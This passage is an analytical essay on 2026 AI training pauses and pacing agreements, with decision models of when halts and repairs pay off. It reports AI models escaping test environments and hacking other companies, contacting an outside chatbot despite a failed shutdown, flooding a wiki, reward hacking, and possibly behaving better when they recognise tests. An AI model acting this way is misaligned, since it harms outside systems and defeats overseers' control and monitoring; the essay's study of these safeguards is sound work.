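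Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promise distorted the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a very damaging pause, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it had not. He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

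Critics object more to the broken promise than to the reasoning. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this commitment was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should hold the company accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the previous exception applied when another developer reached a danger threshold first, while Anthropic may now be the first to cross one. He fears that pointing to worse competitors will become an excuse for almost anything.

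Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise makes the release of very risky models more likely. They also think a real pause would have been a credible warning to governments. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept.

Gan's model gives the critics limited support, since one company's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. But the three companies in the model are equally careful, whereas Anthropic's argument is about less careful competitors. The policy's history also shows that a document does little to bind a company that is free to rewrite it. Karnofsky's complaint about distorted judgement applies to any company that decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold. An outside assessor would reduce that pressure on its judgement, but not the danger from a rival.

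The member at q = 0.5 could deal with the rival more directly by promising to halt if the rival halts and to continue otherwise. The result is then worth 0 or −25, which avoids the −50 of abandoning alone. This works only if each company can see whether the other has halted.

### The calls for a common pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories ask the US government to back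 an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but the letter does not call for a pause.

OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A week before the letter, the company had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

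In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, Anthropic committed only to the first of the essay's three steps, letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the other two were requests to everyone else. Within two days, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies had joined the call.

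On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the first joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan notes that it is voluntary, has no penalties and leaves each company free to go as fast as it likes. In his model, even if every company raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the companies would also race faster.

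In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, audits, evaluators with access similar to that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

A common pace replaces several independent judgements with one, so a mistake by whoever sets the pace affects every company. It could also help established companies restrict competition, and Gan points out that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

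### What inspectors would need to see

Under Gan's assumptions, each company would be tempted to cheat. If all three agreed to the common pace and one secretly returned to spending 50% of its computing power on capabilities research, by his formulas it would finish 51 months ahead of the others. Its chance of winning the prize would rise from one in three to 96%. The risk of catastrophe would rise from 6% to about 39%, but the company would still expect to be about 40% better off.

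Counting chips would not expose this, because companies use the same chips for capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing. That is a reason to place evaluators inside companies, with access to training records and staff, instead of relying on published reports.

They would also have to notice a breach quickly, and more quickly as time went on. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while research is slow. By month 60 of the common pace, each company would have about a thousand times its initial computing power. A company that returned to 50% could then complete the remaining development in about 12 days, so even a monthly audit could come too late. Limiting the growth of computing power as well would give inspectors more time.

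Secrecy makes restraint harder even when no one breaks an agreement. Gan describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. In the model, high risk rules out a permanent race, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Rules for American companies would also not cover foreign developers, and American inspectors could not visit those developers without the consent of the foreign governments.

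## The training pauses of 2026

Companies need rivals or governments to set a common pace, but each can halt its own work whenever it likes. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so several times in 2026. Most of these halts affected *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Developers call each task, together with its tools and automatic grader, an *environment*. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating.

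| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking | One run, which went back to an earlier checkpoint | Three days of training lost | Changes to the environments |
| Anthropic, April | More flawed environments than staff could vet | Changes to the environments | About a month | A new certificate for each repaired environment |
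| OpenAI, summer | A break-in at another company, and signs that a new model might be dangerous | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Tighter security and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | The same | Its largest planned run | Still on hold on 26 August | More evidence that the model behaves as intended |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by its models during tests | Some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk environments | Several weeks for the environments | Real-time monitoring |
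| OpenAI, September | A model's contact with an outside chatbot | Training, tests and tool use for its most capable models | About four weeks | Proven fixes and further simulated attacks |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress on security and alignment |

### A rollback and a freeze

The model in the February rollback was Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, besides writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, it had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding disclaimers and caveats to its answers.

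To justify the rollback, the company only had to believe that removing the habit was worth three days of training. It did not have to judge what the finished model would be worth. In the halted-run example, lowering q by one percentage point adds 2.5 to the value of continuing. If three days of training were worth 1, lowering q by 0.4 percentage points would make up for losing them.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Its automated reviewers flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to rule on each flag. Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

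In April the company therefore froze all changes to the environments it used to train its products. Over roughly a month, one group rebuilt the underlying software and the review process while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. The share with problems may have been higher, because Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms and that other flaws had gone undetected.

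A separate security drive that began the same month disrupted product development more. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

### OpenAI's summer halts

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it also locked away the model mainly responsible.

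Another reason to halt emerged on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It had rated previous models no higher than "High", the level below. OpenAI had committed to pausing development at the critical threshold in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to that incident.

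This works like a strong precautionary principle, because the burden of proof fell on those who wanted to proceed.

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. Some Astra training continued because it already met the new security standard, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments. One lasting burden is monitoring, which takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

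OpenAI had also passed up less disruptive chances to halt. In late May, an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. About a month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation did not need to be stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, agents caused an outage on an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how much the earlier team had seen. The Hugging Face break-in followed within days.

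By August, OpenAI was halting training on its newest models. It accepts that some early signals should have prompted a quicker response. Those signals look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, but halting one evaluation in June would only have delayed some test results, so even a weak signal could have justified it.

OpenAI used a narrower halt for another model, which it had trained to work for long periods without giving up. When the model reached the limits of its test environment, it sometimes tried to escape. According to a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, OpenAI suspended internal access, built new tests from the failures, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* adds that the new safeguards examine whole sequences of actions instead of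 isolated steps. The suspension gave the developers time to write tests for problems they had found through real use.

### The second OpenAI pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be training offline contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. This account comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's incident report.

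OpenAI paused training, evaluations and tool use for its most capable models until it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing. It abandoned the run involved but planned to build a similar model in a new run with better alignment training. This is the clearest case of an abandoned run among the year's halts.

The pause ended on 23 October, four weeks after OpenAI announced it. Before resuming, the company had its strongest models attack its defences. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* indicate that the models found ways out of isolated machines, new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage, quotes the company as saying it found weaknesses in nearly all the services it had left connected after July.

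Developers who learn this have good reason to change their plans. OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training without internet access. It intends to keep the models offline until it believes its safeguards can prevent unauthorised actions on the internet.

Training offline reduces x, the probability that a bad system does irreversible damage before further training reveals the problem. This strengthens the case for going ahead in order to learn more, as long as the models really are offline. In September, OpenAI had also believed that its models were offline.

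### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

Anthropic's summer pause followed break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests. The company stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that can block an attempted escape and alert a person. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

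The delay announced on 30 November was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the start of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing products stayed on sale. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security. It also disclosed that it had held back general releases of new models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited internal use of one model pending more tests.

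If a company delays the start of training, no expensive half-trained model sits idle, and the company can use its computers for something else. But developers have no new model to examine, so they can't find out whether training would produce a new habit.

Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). So the delay has a minimum length but no maximum, and the company judges its own progress. The exit criteria for the teams reassigned in spring seem a better approach, because people can check whether a team has met a written standard. What the company means by "satisfied" may change after six weeks in which competitors have kept working.

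### What the halts bought

The February rollback and OpenAI's suspension of access to one model required little sacrifice. The April freeze mainly provided information about the environments, and the hold on OpenAI's largest run was meant to provide information about how its models behave. The other halts mainly allowed time for repairs, though OpenAI's simulated attacks in the autumn also revealed flaws it had not known about.

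To see when a repair justifies a pause, suppose that pausing and restarting loses 10, as in the earlier example, and that the repair turns a fraction f of bad systems into good ones. Resuming after the repair is then worth

90 − 250q(1 − f)

The table shows what three rules choose when q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Share of bad systems repaired | Expected value at q = 0.3 | Worst-case rule | Regret over the set |
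|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Continue | Abandon | Pause and repair |
| 20% | Pause and repair | Abandon | Pause and repair |
| 50% | Pause and repair | Pause and repair | Pause and repair |

If the repair fixes more than 40% of bad systems, every committee member prefers the repair and the three rules agree. If the pause loses only 1 instead of 10, the repair needs to fix only about 21%. The disagreement about q therefore matters less when the pause loses little and the repair fixes a large share of bad systems.

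The best evidence that such repairs matter comes from an experiment Anthropic published in August. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the resulting model escaped its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly.

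This supports the decision to remove flawed environments, but it does not give a value for f. The experimental model trained only on flawed environments, while the normal mix also contains many sound ones. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour. A company may know that a repair helps without knowing whether it fixes 10% or 50% of bad systems.

All the conditions for resuming training concerned containment, monitoring or behaviour. A board can meet such conditions within weeks, but meeting them does not reduce the uncertainty about the long-run term L. Someone who halted training because they could not tell whether more capable AI would improve the next century would have no reason to resume when the monitors were ready.

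### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

In August, OpenAI announced a rule under which its safety, security and research teams are paged for the most serious monitoring alerts. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes the pause as automatic, but according to OpenAI's own posts, staff decide whether to pause, and fully automatic shutdown is a goal.

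After half an hour, staff often won't know whether an alert is real. Under Bewley's assumption of inertia, the run would continue while that question was unresolved. OpenAI's rule makes pausing the default, so people who want to continue have to produce the evidence.

Suppose that 1 in 100 serious alerts is real. Letting a real breach continue loses 150, a lengthy pause loses 1, and a 30-minute pause loses 0.1. Within 30 minutes, staff clear 90% of false alerts but also 20% of real ones. If they instead had to prove an alert real before halting, they would succeed for half of the real ones. The table gives the expected loss per 100 alerts.

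| Default | If no breach does its damage in the first half-hour | If a fifth of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Continue unless staff prove the alert real | 75.5 | 90.5 |
| Pause after 30 minutes unless staff prove it false | 40.7 | 64.7 |
| Pause at once, then resume if staff prove it false | 50.7 | 50.7 |

With these figures, OpenAI's rule is better than waiting for proof of danger. Only about 7% of the alerts that staff cannot clear are real, but pausing for all of them is worth it because each pause loses so little. Pausing immediately is best if more than about 8% of real breaches do their damage within 30 minutes. That may be one reason to want automatic shutdown as models get faster.

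The rule's weak point is the decision to clear an alert. A researcher who wants to keep a run going has a motive to call the alert false, and Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed flags on flawed environments. If staff wrongly cleared half of the real alerts instead of a fifth, the expected loss would rise from 40.7 to 85.4, which is worse than waiting for proof of danger. This is why the word "conclusively" matters, and why having someone outside the project make the decision would help.

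The rule also cannot help if nobody is monitoring the run. OpenAI had not applied its chain-of-thought monitors to the evaluations behind the Hugging Face break-in. It estimates that its newer system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In September the monitor raised an alert, but the shutdown failed. If that alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff should have stopped the run about two hours earlier than they did.

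A training run continues by default, but once stopped, it stays stopped until someone approves a restart. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These should probably be different people, since someone who expects to have to defend every halt may hesitate to call one.

### What happened afterwards

The September incident came weeks after OpenAI had paused to strengthen its research environments, so the summer repairs were incomplete, though they may have prevented other incidents. After July, the company had closed some routes to the internet but left others open for purposes such as logging. In the autumn, its simulated attacks found flaws in most of the routes it had left open.

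Outsiders were also judging the summer pause from an incomplete record. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged a previously undisclosed incident in which its agents had written to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Like the late reports of deaths in the arrhythmia trial, such discoveries can make the evidence for a halt look stronger or weaker in retrospect.

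OpenAI eventually released Astra, and one version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by early December. As XenoSpectrum reported, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

Even after OpenAI's September incident, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's pauses worked and OpenAI's did not, because nobody has seen the models the companies would have trained without pausing. Both companies also changed their monitoring, security and alignment training at around the same time, so the effect of the extra weeks is hard to separate from the effects of those changes.

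Even a clear result would be weak evidence, because each company would have only one model to judge by. Suppose a repair either halves the share of bad systems from 30% to 15% or does nothing, and the developers think the two are equally likely. If the next system turns out good, the probability that the repair worked rises only from 50% to 55%. If the system turns out bad, the probability falls to 33%.

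A halt can also be the right decision even if it achieves nothing visible. With the imperfect test used earlier, developers at q = 0.3 should pause before an irreversible step, although 62% of systems will pass the test and their developers will then resume as planned. To judge whether those pauses were wasted, critics would need to ask what the developers knew beforehand, how much they were likely to lose by pausing and which results would have changed their plans.

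### Too small, or needless?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify instead of "ad hoc decisions", and thought serious preventive controls were still missing. Others wanted companies to act before an incident. Anthropic's November delay partly addresses this, but Mowshowitz still considers even the company's best safety practices "woefully inadequate".

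Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quantifies the objection. In the AI Futures Project's model, delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The project expects a longer delay from another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each newly trained frontier model for capabilities research. It estimates that keeping this promise throughout the period of fastest progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

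Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

Lifland estimated how far the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic's main stated purpose was to repair its security and alignment methods before the run began. Six weeks of repairs could be valuable even if the finished model arrived only a few days late. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley points out that the delay came with other measures that took substantial resources, such as moving researchers to safety work. Whether these measures achieve much depends on how quickly the repairs reduce danger,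 which neither Anthropic nor Lifland has measured.

In August, Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a halt like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days later it disclosed that it too had paused some training, and that it had rolled back one run and frozen its environments earlier in the year. The summer pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and harden its test environments, Anthropic said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic's guardrails had therefore not removed the need to pause, though they may have made a longer halt unnecessary.

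The case against long pauses is stronger than the case against short ones. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he expects great benefits and thinks developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he also considers six weeks a large sacrifice, because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if all other American progress stopped too.

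Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although one day's trading can have many causes. The company also continued its smaller-scale research. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by only a few days, which equally weakens the complaint that it sacrificed too much and the claim that it slowed the race.
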